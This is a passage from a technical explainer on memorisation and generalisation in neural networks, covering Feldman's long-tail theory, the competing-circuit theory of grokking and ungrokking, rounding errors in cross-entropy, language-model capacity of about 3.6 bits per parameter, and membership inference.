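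The same reasoning covers some wrong labels. If a mislabelled picture is the only one of its kind, the given label is still the best guess as long as most labels in the dataset are right. If the picture belongs to a common kind, the other pictures of that kind reveal the mistake, and storing the wrong label may do harm.

The argument depends on the data containing kinds whose frequency is around 1/n. Almost all the benefit of storing single examples comes from these kinds, and Feldman shows that when none exist, not storing single examples adds negligible error. For pictures, the argument also assumes that the answer to one example carries over to others of its kind. He shows that this holds for some simple models and expects it to hold for neural networks. The label must also be hard to work out from the rest of the data. In clock arithmetic, a network that has found the rule can work out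 every label, so it gains nothing from storing examples. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

Feldman also points to differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the trained network. In one set of experiments he cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Privately trained networks mainly fail on unusual pictures, as the theory predicts. The evidence is indirect, though, because private training also adds random noise, which could itself lower accuracy.

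### Finding the examples that matter

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They estimated the scores by training networks on random subsets with 70% of the data, as Lukasik and colleagues later did. They used 2,000 training runs for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.

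About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a score of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring pictures included unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing the 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised examples therefore contributed more than average, but most of the network's accuracy came from patterns it could learn from the remaining two-thirds of the data.

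The theory also predicts that a memorised example will help with the few test pictures that resemble it. To check this, Feldman and Zhang calculated how much including each training example changed the chance of a correct answer on each test picture of the same class. They kept the pairs in which this influence was at least 0.15 and the training example's memorisation score was at least 0.25.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test pictures involved | Share of the test set | Test pictures depending on one training example |
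|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100, removing all the training examples in these pairs reduced test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Storing these labels helped with a small group of similar pictures and made almost no difference elsewhere.

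Part of the effect comes from how the datasets were put together. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, especially in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these were separate pictures that looked alike. MNIST has many similar examples of each digit and few rare kinds, so its low numbers also fit the theory.

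Feldman and Zhang also tried a version of the measurement that took less computation, but it missed nearly all the memorised examples. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, kept its inner layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. With this method, 38 training examples had scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The inner layers had already placed the unusual pictures close to others with the same label, so the last layer had almost nothing left to memorise.

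Other researchers have taken the theory beyond images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test on language tasks, and Lukasik and colleagues cite two studies that confirm the theory on language datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new inputs that combine several rare features that a network may have memorised from different examples.

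### Whether larger networks memorise more

A larger network can memorise less than a smaller one, even though it has more room. Lukasik and colleagues calculated Feldman's score for image classifiers of different sizes, including a family called ResNet with 8 to 110 layers. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to 20 layers, as larger networks fitted more of the training set. It then fell slightly, because training accuracy was already about 100% while accuracy on left-out examples kept improving, which narrowed the difference between the two. On ImageNet, where the networks never reached 100% training accuracy, the average score kept rising with size.

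The average does not show that individual examples changed in opposite directions. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, and larger networks had more examples at both ends. If changes of less than 0.05 count as no change, 24.3% of the CIFAR-100 examples had a constant score, 17.5% rose with network size, 14.5% fell, and 31.6% rose and then fell. The rest followed no clear pattern. Lukasik and colleagues state in their summary that larger models memorise most examples less, but these counts support this only weakly, because the examples that fell and those that rose and then fell together make up less than half of the total (46.1%). With a cut-off of 0.1, the rising group makes up 29.8% of examples and is the largest apart from the constant group.

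The examples with rising scores were often ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a picture of a sunflower with a bee on it, while those with falling scores tended to be difficult but correctly labelled. A larger network can apparently work out more of the difficult labels from other pictures, but it has to store labels that no pattern would predict.

These scores also allow a more direct test of the objection about order. Some researchers estimate an example's difficulty by averaging the probability that the network gives to the correct label throughout training, which is high for examples learned early. Earlier work had found that this average closely tracks a measure related to Feldman's score. But Lukasik and colleagues found that the distribution of the averages had one peak, while that of the scores had two, and that the averages did not reproduce many of the changes in the scores with network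 size. How early a network learns an example is therefore related to whether it memorises the label, but neither can simply be inferred from the other.

Lower memorisation can also accompany better test accuracy. In distillation, a small network learns from the outputs of a large one instead of from the original labels. Lukasik and colleagues found that this lowered the small network's memorisation scores and improved its accuracy on new pictures. In one comparison, 97.2% of the examples with reduced scores came from the group whose scores rise with network size. Feldman never claimed that every stored label is useful, so these results don't contradict him. The large network's outputs may help the small one avoid storing ambiguous or wrong labels, which it could not have identified from the original labels alone.

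### Suppressing memorisation during training

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied memorisation while a network was learning an ordinary task. They gave every training picture a second, random label and trained a small extra output layer to predict this label from the network's inner activity. Learning the random labels changes only the extra layer, so its success shows how much the main network's inner layers distinguish individual training pictures.

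In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the extra layer's accuracy was low in the early epochs. It began to rise shortly before epoch 20, around when training and test accuracy started to diverge, and reached about 70% by the end. The researchers also froze the main network at each stage and trained a new extra layer from scratch, and its accuracy was again low for the early stages. These results support the order that Arpit and colleagues proposed, in a much larger network and without any noise in the main task. However, the extra layer's accuracy only measures information about single pictures, and the network may not use all of that information to choose its answers.

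Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that pushes the main network to make the random labels unpredictable. On the full ImageNet training set, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%, while training accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy but left training accuracy unchanged, for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The penalty did not help when they trained on small subsets of ImageNet, even though networks trained on those subsets memorised more. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the penalty left the network unable to recognise the classes with few examples.

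Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind to reveal the real patterns, and hurts when it has enough. This agrees with Feldman's argument about rare kinds of example. The penalty also brought large gains when Becker and colleagues deliberately added wrong labels.

The gain on the full dataset is weaker evidence that networks do better without memorising. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, the random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6, so some of the memorisation had moved to earlier layers. Applying it to all 12 layers suppressed the random-label predictions in every layer but did not improve test accuracy.

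## The case that a memorising and a generalising circuit compete on weight size

Becker and colleagues suppressed memorisation with a purpose-built penalty. Varma and colleagues argue that ordinary weight decay also works against memorising if the training set is large enough. In their theory, a network can store the training answers with one mechanism and compute the rule with another, and weight decay shifts it towards whichever needs smaller weights. They used this theory to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. A network that has learned a rule should lose it if it is trained further on too few examples, and a network trained on just the right number of examples might settle partway between storing the answers and computing the rule.

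### Larger logits from the same weights

Varma and colleagues use the word "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can both give the right answer on every training example, but training can still favour one over the other because their losses can differ.

Once a network has every training answer right, multiplying all its logits by the same number above 1 always lowers the cross-entropy loss. The loss on a single example is

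loss = ln(1 + sum over wrong answers of e^(wrong logit − correct logit))

Every difference in the exponents is negative, so scaling up the logits shrinks every term in the sum. On the clock with 113 hours, the loss is about 0.005 if the correct logit is 10 above each of the other 112, and about 0.0000002 if it is 20 above them.

Larger logits usually take larger weights, though, and weight decay adds α · ½‖θ‖² to the loss. Training settles where slightly larger weights would raise this penalty by as much as they lowered the cross-entropy. That point depends on a circuit's efficiency, meaning how large its logits are for a given parameter norm. Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 20 to put the correct logit 10 above the rest, and the memorising circuit needs 30. The penalties are then 200α and 450α, so a network that relies on the memorising circuit can reduce its total loss by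 weakening that circuit and strengthening the generalising one, even though its training answers stay the same.

This would explain grokking if the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. The network would first fit its training set with the memorising circuit, then gradually replace that circuit with the generalising one. The theory assumes the slower learning without explaining it. One suggestion is that a rule needs several parts that are useless without each other.

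This exchange is easy to see in a network that Pearce and colleagues trained to report whether the first three of thirty random binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. While the network was memorising its 1,200 training sequences, it had large weights on all thirty digits. Weight decay then shrank the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and test accuracy jumped when the last of these weights were nearly gone. Cross-entropy on the training set rose slightly just before the jump, because the smaller weights made the network's predictions a little less confident. Most of the weights changed smoothly throughout, despite the sudden change in accuracy.

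### What one more example costs

The theory depends on the generalising circuit being more efficient. Varma and colleagues explain why it would be by considering what happens when the training set grows by one example.

If two networks are trained with weight decay, one on D examples and the other on the same examples plus one more, the second can't be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would have had a lower total loss on the original D examples, and training on them should have found it. So on average, efficiency can only fall or stay the same as the training set grows.

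The outcome depends on whether the first network already gives the right answer to the new example. If it does, the cross-entropy hardly changes and the same weights remain the best choice. Otherwise, the loss on the new example is large, and the network needs larger weights to reduce it.

In clock arithmetic, the rule gives the right answer for any new pair, so the generalising circuit should be as efficient with 10,000 training pairs as with 2,000. A lookup table has no entry for a new pair, so the memorising circuit has to change almost every time a pair is added and should become less efficient.

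With a handful of examples, storing the answers probably takes less weight than computing a rule. If the memorising circuit starts out more efficient but becomes less so as examples are added, while the generalising circuit's efficiency stays constant, the two must be equally efficient at some number of examples, called the critical dataset size. Weight decay favours the memorising circuit below this size and the generalising circuit above it. Some tasks have so few possible inputs that even the complete set may be smaller than the critical size.

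The critical size should also be the same for any strength of weight decay, since it depends only on how the two circuits compare in weight size. Stronger weight decay may speed up the change from one circuit to the other, but it shouldn't allow a network to generalise from fewer examples. This prediction is a useful test of the theory because one might have expected the opposite.

### Two lookup tables with adjustable strengths

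Varma and colleagues checked their reasoning in a toy model that uses two fixed tables as the circuits instead of a real network. The generalising table lists the right answers for the training and test inputs, while the memorising table lists the right answers for the training inputs and wrong ones for the test inputs. Each table gives a logit of 1 to the answer it lists and 0 to all others. The model multiplies the generalising table's logits by a strength w_G and the memorising table's by a strength w_M, then adds the results. Training adjusts only the strengths.

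Each strength is the product of two numbers, which makes it possible to control how fast the strength grows. One number starts at zero for both circuits. The other starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the generalising circuit. Each number grows at a rate that depends on the size of the other, so the generalising circuit grows very slowly at first.

The total loss is

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · [(w_G^(1/κ) · P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) · P_M)²]

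where P_G and P_M are the parameter norms of the two circuits at a strength of 1, so a smaller P means a more efficient circuit. The number κ describes how fast logits grow when the weights do. In a plain ReLU network with κ layers and no thresholds, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 2^κ.

With P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, the model grokked. The generalising circuit's strength began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then took over. When the researchers raised P_G to 4, making the generalising circuit less efficient than the memorising one, its strength never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they gave both circuits the same starting values, the test loss fell together with the training loss. The simulation shows that the theory's ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks grok for this reason.

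The model also shows when training keeps both circuits and when it keeps only one. The circuits' tables agree on the training set, so the cross-entropy depends only on the sum of the strengths, and the best split has the smallest penalty. Each circuit's penalty is proportional to w^(2/κ). The table below gives the penalty, in units of αP²/2, for a total strength of 4 when both circuits are equally efficient.

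| κ | One circuit with strength 4 | Two circuits with strength 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.83 |

Splitting the strength gives a smaller weight penalty when κ is 1, and concentrating it gives a smaller penalty when κ is 4. If κ is at least 2, any circuit less efficient than the best one ends up with zero strength. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. The generalising circuit has half the norm of the memorising one, so it should end up with eight times the strength.

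In a mixture, some memorising remains even when the training set is large. Vikrant Varma pointed this out in a 2024 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, and said the theory therefore predicts a small remaining gap between training and test performance. He said that such a gap does exist and that its size should be predictable from the measured efficiencies. The paper doesn't make this prediction.

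At the critical size, a κ of 2 or more would mean that a network either groks fully or not at all. A smaller κ would allow it to settle on an even mixture of the two circuits, with middling test accuracy. The theory doesn't determine which of these happens in a real network.

### The trigonometric circuit

To test the theory on real networks, the researchers had to know what the generalising circuit looks like. For addition modulo 113, it is the rule that Nanda and colleagues had found, which scores each candidate answer c by adding up the waves cos(w(a + b − c)) for a few values of w = 2πk/113. Their one-layer transformer computes each wave in three steps:

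1. The input weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b.
2. The middle layers multiply and combine these values to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so the network can keep them in its weights.

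None of these steps takes a remainder, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point. For 50 + 80 = 130 and k = 14, the angle for 130 is 14 full turns past the angle for 17, so both have the same sine and cosine.

The main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines with these frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in its logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. This is strong evidence that the network computes its answers this way, because it comes from altering the network as well as observing it.

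They also followed the generalising circuit through training. It grew gradually while test accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay was removing the memorised answers. This fits the idea of competing circuits, because the generalising circuit can't determine the network's answer until its logits exceed those of the memorising circuit. In the toy model, test accuracy would go straight from 0% to 100% at that point. In real networks it passes through the values in between. Varma, in his interview with Filan, attributed this to the generalising circuit being more confident about some pairs than others.

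### Weight size at equal logits

The most direct test of the theory compares the parameter norms of the two circuits at the same logit size. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 so that each network contained only one kind of circuit. They used random labels to produce the memorising circuit, which is reasonable only if networks store random answers in much the same way as true ones. They used large training sets to produce the generalising circuit, and checked that more than 95% of the logits' size came from the waves described above.

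They varied the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. For each run they recorded the average correct logit and the parameter norm, then sorted the runs into six bands by logit size. Within a band, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of training examples, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed level. Both results agree with the argument about adding one example.

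The trends are clear, but individual runs vary widely. The memorising networks had a much wider range of norms than the generalising ones, and at the extremes some were more efficient. Among the generalising networks, a plot of all the runs together shows no obvious link between norm and logit size. Larger norms go with larger logits only among runs with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay.

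The researchers suspect that each algorithm has many possible circuits and that the starting weights determine which one training finds. The generalising circuit, for instance, can use different frequencies, and Varma told Filan that networks also differ in how many frequencies they use and how strongly. If so, training often misses the most efficient circuit, but the argument about adding one example assumes that training finds the best solution available.

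### Ungrokking

A grokked network should go back to memorising if its training set shrinks below the critical size, because the table is then more efficient than the rule. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, continued training on a small subset, and measured accuracy on the removed pairs.

Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the missing pairs fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed at 100%. As the theory had predicted, the change was sharp and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The researchers repeated the test on nine other tasks, which used other kinds of modular arithmetic and combinations of permutations. In many of them, test accuracy again fell, often to almost zero. In most, the threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay.

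Ungrokking happens without any new training data, since every pair in the subset was already in the original training set. This distinguishes it from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill when it trains on new material. Varma argued in the interview with Filan that ungrokking counts against two other explanations of grokking. One is that a network groks when it drifts by chance into a good solution, and the other is that it groks when it finally finds a useful way to represent the numbers. Neither explains why removing examples should make a grokked network lose the solution and representation it already has.

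Weight decay should still affect how long ungrokking takes. Varma said he was fairly sure weaker weight decay had made it slower, but the team did not publish that result.

### Semi-grokking

Semi-grokking is a delayed rise to middling test accuracy, and it should happen only when the two circuits are about equally efficient. It is hard to produce because the time needed to grok rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. The efficiencies also vary with the random seed, so nobody can pick a dataset size in advance that will balance them. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks, ten seeds for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs (about 12% to 16% of the grid). They used sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size and relied on chance variation to balance the circuits in some runs.

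At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, including one that finished with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. In a run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suggest that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule. They could not explain why the test loss rose again at around 32 million epochs.

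Semi-grokking occurred in six of 200 runs, which shows that it can happen but is a weak test of the theory, because the theory is also consistent with every network settling on a single circuit. Some of the six might have generalised fully with more training, as the researchers expect. The ungrokking experiments provide better evidence for mixtures. Networks that had started with the full rule settled at middling accuracy when trained on subsets of intermediate size. In the same runs, the ratio between the logits from the rule and those from the rest of the network rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. The toy model predicts such an increase when κ is below 2, though the researchers warn that their method of separating the two kinds of logits tends to attribute some of the memorising to the rule.

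### Where the numbers fail

The critical dataset size differs between networks that start from random weights and networks that have already grokked, so it doesn't depend only on the efficiency of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues found that a semi-grokking run reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule stayed at about 70% with 800 to 1,000. They conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training influence which circuits a network finds.

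On small datasets, networks that started from the full rule also ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, which had therefore missed a better solution. A network may fail to generalise from 1,000 pairs because the table is more efficient, or because training never found an efficient enough version of the rule.

The theory also does not predict a number for the critical size, as Varma confirmed to Filan. The team tried some numerical predictions, which failed. They had expected the logits of a real circuit to grow as a power of its parameter norm, as they do in the toy model, but nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict this. The measurements may be at fault, for instance because of the use of random labels. But without such a power law, a real network has no definite value of κ, so the condition that separates mixtures from single winners can't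 be applied to it directly.

The model also simplifies by assuming that the circuits have separate weights and interact only through the sum of their logits. Varma called this "completely unrealistic" in the interview, because circuits in a real network share many of their weights, but said that the model still makes good predictions. So far, those predictions have been about the direction of a trend, whether a threshold exists and whether weight decay moves it, not about particular values.

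### Grokking without weight decay

Without weight decay, the theory doesn't explain why a network would replace one circuit with another that fits the training set equally well. But Power and colleagues, among others, saw grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and accept that it makes their explanation incomplete.

They don't accept that this makes the explanation wrong. They suggest that some other effect also favours the generalising circuit, such as a tendency of ordinary training towards certain solutions even without a penalty, and that the speed of the change depends on the combined strength of this effect and weight decay. Weaker weight decay would then slow grokking without preventing it, which is what experiments show. They acknowledge that this part of their reply is speculation.

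Filan suggested testing this by making a network grok without weight decay and then continuing to train it on smaller and smaller subsets of the data. Varma agreed that the theory predicts a threshold there too, if training favours the more efficient circuit. Efficiency might then have to mean something other than small weights, such as using few parameters or withstanding interference from other circuits.

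Such an effect, if it exists, isn't always strong enough. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition without weight decay. It began to generalise and then went back to memorising, even though its representation of the numbers was still periodic.

### Rounding errors and runaway logits

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) instead blame rounding errors for networks' frequent failure to grok without weight decay. In the 32-bit format that networks commonly use, adding a number much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. When the correct logit is far enough ahead, rounding removes the other logits' exponentials from the sum of all the exponentials, so the computed loss is exactly zero and the example no longer pushes the correct logit up. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen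 (2026) calculate that this happens at a lead of about 16.6 over the other logits taken together. In a 64-bit format, it happens at about 36.7.

Prieto and colleagues trained plain networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With a large enough training set, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when the rounding errors set in, which happened later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. When the networks were trained on 40% of the grid, the errors set in before test accuracy had improved. Learning stopped in a similar way when the researchers set the gradient on the correct logit to zero, so the rounding errors probably caused the earlier stops.

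They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly, and called the result StableMax. With this change, networks grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay or any other regularisation. Their parameter norm rose substantially in the process, so neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary for grokking.

The errors arise because the logits keep growing. After a network reaches 100% training accuracy, the updates mostly point along the existing weights, especially in the last layers, so they make the logits larger without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay leads to grokking mainly because it pulls the weights back along this direction, which prevents both the wasted updates and the rounding errors.

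To test this, they removed the part of each update that lies along the current weights. Networks then generalised without first memorising, and in one experiment reached 100% test accuracy within 400 updates. The explanation also accounts for earlier reports of grokking without regularisation in shallow networks trained on squared error. That loss goes up again if the logits overshoot their targets, so scaling them up indefinitely doesn't help.

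These results contradict the theory of competing circuits less than it may seem. Efficiency is the size of the logits relative to the norm, so a network can become more efficient while its norm rises if its logits rise enough. Prieto and colleagues also cite a proof by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li that, in networks of this type, ordinary training keeps increasing the correct logit's lead relative to the size of the weights, even after the network fits all its training data. This closely resembles the additional effect that Varma and colleagues suggested, and rounding errors would stop it early. Removing the part of each update that lies along the weights has a similar result, because the norm then hardly changes and the network can lower its loss only by getting larger leads from weights of the same size.

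The missing memorisation phase is harder to reconcile with the theory. If memorising circuits are faster to learn, a network should still memorise first, whichever circuit is more efficient. Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by representing each number as a random string of 14 binary digits instead of a separate symbol, which they say makes the pairs harder to memorise. The delay therefore depends on how easily a network can store its examples, which the comparison of the circuits' efficiencies leaves out.

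Barron and colleagues corrected the rounding error without replacing the loss. If m is the lead of the correct logit, the push on that logit is

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

The two sides are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds the left side to zero once m is large, while the right side stays accurate. The correction was tested on addition modulo 31. The set-up was based on that of Varma and colleagues, with half the grid used for training and with weight decay.

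| Loss function | Number format | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 32-bit | 94.3% |
| Standard cross-entropy | 64-bit | 100% |
| Corrected cross-entropy | 32-bit | 100% |
| StableMax | 32-bit | 97.3% |

Rounding errors can thus interfere with grokking even with weight decay. But they probably don't explain the results on competing circuits because, according to Barron and colleagues, Nanda's and Varma's teams both used 64-bit numbers to guard against them.

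The experiments also support the first step of the theory, the balance between the loss and weight decay. The lead of the correct logit kept growing without weight decay but levelled off with it. It levelled off close to ln(1/ε), where ε is a small constant in the training algorithm that prevents division by zero. For ε = 10⁻⁸ the formula gives 18.4, and the measured lead was 17.9. A network's confidence therefore depends partly on ε, which doesn't appear in the theory.

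Another experiment by Barron and colleagues suggests that weight decay does more than prevent rounding errors. They trained plain networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard loss, test accuracy reached 61%, then fell to 23% when the rounding errors caused a spike in the loss. With the corrected loss, test accuracy reached 85%. In separate runs on the same task, networks trained with the corrected loss and some weight decay reached 100%. But those runs also used a different value of ε, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference.

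## The case that networks memorise until their capacity is full

The theory of competing circuits assumes that a network has room for both the table and the rule. Morris and colleagues measured how many bits of its training data a language model can hold. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. They report that these models store their training data until this capacity is full, and start to generalise when the data exceed it. They put the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model's size can be compared directly with the size of its training set.

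### Subtracting what a reference model knows

A language model may complete a sentence correctly because it has stored the sentence, or because anyone who knows the language could guess the ending. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues use a reference model, which stands for knowledge of the whole distribution that the training texts come from. They define the unintended memorisation of a text x as

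unintended memorisation = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here θ is the reference model, θ̂ is the trained model, and H is the number of bits in the shortest description of x for someone who has the models after the bar. The difference is the number of bits the trained model removes from that description beyond those the reference model already removes. Under this definition, the rest of the trained model's information about x counts as generalisation.

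Nobody can calculate the shortest possible description of a text, so the researchers estimate it from likelihoods. If a model gives a text a probability of p, a compression program can use the model to store the text in about −log₂ p bits. For the second term, they use whichever of the two models gives the text a higher probability, so the estimate becomes

unintended memorisation ≈ log₂ [max(p̂(x), p(x)) / p(x)]

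where p is the reference model's probability and p̂ is the trained model's. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻²⁵, the description shrinks from 40 bits to 25, and the trained model has memorised 15 bits. If the trained model does no better than the reference, the result is zero.

On the clock with 113 hours, a reference model that has the rule already assigns a probability close to 1 to the right answer for 50 + 80. A trained network can therefore save almost no bits on that pair, even if it has stored the pair as a table entry. The measure misses this kind of memorisation, as Feldman's score does. If the label is random, the reference model can only guess, so a network that has stored the label saves the full 6.82 bits.

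### Filling networks with random strings

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training GPT-style transformers, which follow the design of OpenAI's GPT models, on random strings. Such strings have no patterns to learn, so the best possible reference is a uniform guess and every bit a network saves is memorised. Song and Ye, who adapted the method to random labels, write the total as

total memorisation = sum over examples of [log₂ V + log₂ p̂(correct label)]

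where V is the number of possible labels. A network that guesses scores zero, and one that is certain of every label scores the full n · log₂ V bits.

Morris and colleagues trained networks of each size on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of memorised bits at first rose with the size of the dataset, because the networks could store everything, and then levelled off. This plateau is the network's capacity, and it grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

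For example, a string of 64 symbols, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 such strings. If it were trained on 50,000 strings, it would still hold only 3.6 million bits, or an average of 72 bits per string.

Capacity depended only slightly on the precision of the weights. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and 3.83 in the 32-bit format. Doubling the storage for each weight raised capacity by about 9%, so training evidently leaves most of the extra bits unused.

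### More text than the network can hold

Real text has patterns, so a network that runs out of room can learn those patterns instead of storing each text separately. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on amounts of text beyond their capacity, the unintended memorisation of each text fell. Some decline would have happened anyway, because more texts were sharing the same space. The networks' loss on new text, which showed a pattern called double descent, is better evidence that they were generalising.

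In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the training set or the network grows. Fitting a curve to noisy points shows how this can happen. Suppose the curve has ten adjustable numbers. With five points, many curves pass through all of them, and the fitting method can choose a smooth one. With ten points, there is usually only one such curve, and it may swing wildly between the points because it has to match their noise. With a hundred points, no curve passes through all of them, and the best-fitting curve averages out much of the noise. Error on new data is therefore highest with about ten training points, when the curve can only just fit them all.

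According to Morris and colleagues, the corresponding point for a language model is where the information in the training set begins to exceed the model's capacity. Beyond it, the model can no longer store each text separately, so it has to save space by using patterns the texts share. These patterns also help it predict new text.

The paper's original summary calls this change "grokking", although it appears between networks trained on different amounts of data, not over time in a single network. The summary of the conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the figure of 3.6 bits but omits the word "grokking".

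### Detecting whether a text was in the training set

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would have a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues compare this with a training set they estimate at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. If the model divided its capacity evenly across the training set, a page of 2,000 characters would get about 8 bits, roughly enough to store one character.

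Capacity matters for membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training set. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that membership inference becomes harder as the dataset grows relative to capacity. They conclude that today's large models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether the average text was in the training set.

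In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger method of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and compared the tested model's loss on the text with the losses of both groups. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random training text above a random outside text, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

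For models with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, trained for one epoch on 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. The method worked better than guessing, but not well enough to identify most texts. One of these models, with 140 million parameters and 7 million training texts, had an AUC of 0.683. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would have had room for an average of 72 bits per text.

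These results agree with the general conclusion but not with a simple dependence on capacity. Every model had the same ratio of data to parameters, so Hayes and colleagues expected detection to be about equally successful for all of them. Instead, the AUC was highest at 85 million parameters and lowest at 489 million, with no steady trend. In another comparison, training a model with 44 million parameters twice on half of a dataset, rather than once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Halving the dataset doubles the capacity available for each text, but the model was also trained on each text twice, and either change could explain the increase.

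The conclusion about average texts doesn't rule out memorising particular ones. A novel takes up about half a megabyte as plain text, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold some 7,000 novels if a model used its capacity that way. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that language models reproduce some of their training data word for word. They did so more often when the model was larger, the text occurred more often in the training data, or the prompt was longer. A text that appears hundreds of times can therefore take up far more than an equal share of the model's capacity.

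### Stored examples and learned features

Two years before Morris and colleagues published their results, Anthropic researchers had seen a similar change in a network small enough to draw. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into just two and then reconstruct the list. Each number in the list is called a feature. Any one feature is zero in 99.9% of the lists, so a typical list has only about ten that are not. The network computes

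x′ = max(WᵀWx + b, 0)

where W turns the list x into two numbers, its transpose Wᵀ turns them back into 10,000, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The two numbers can be plotted as a point on a flat surface.

With a small training set, the network placed its training examples at equal angles around a circle. Each example had its own direction, which the network could use to recall that example's whole list of features. The directions it gave to the features themselves looked disordered. With a large training set, five of the features formed a regular pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest. It reconstructed those five features in any list, including lists outside the training set.

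To follow the change between these two arrangements, the researchers calculated how much of the two-dimensional space each item had to itself:

D = ‖hᵢ‖² / sum over j of (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

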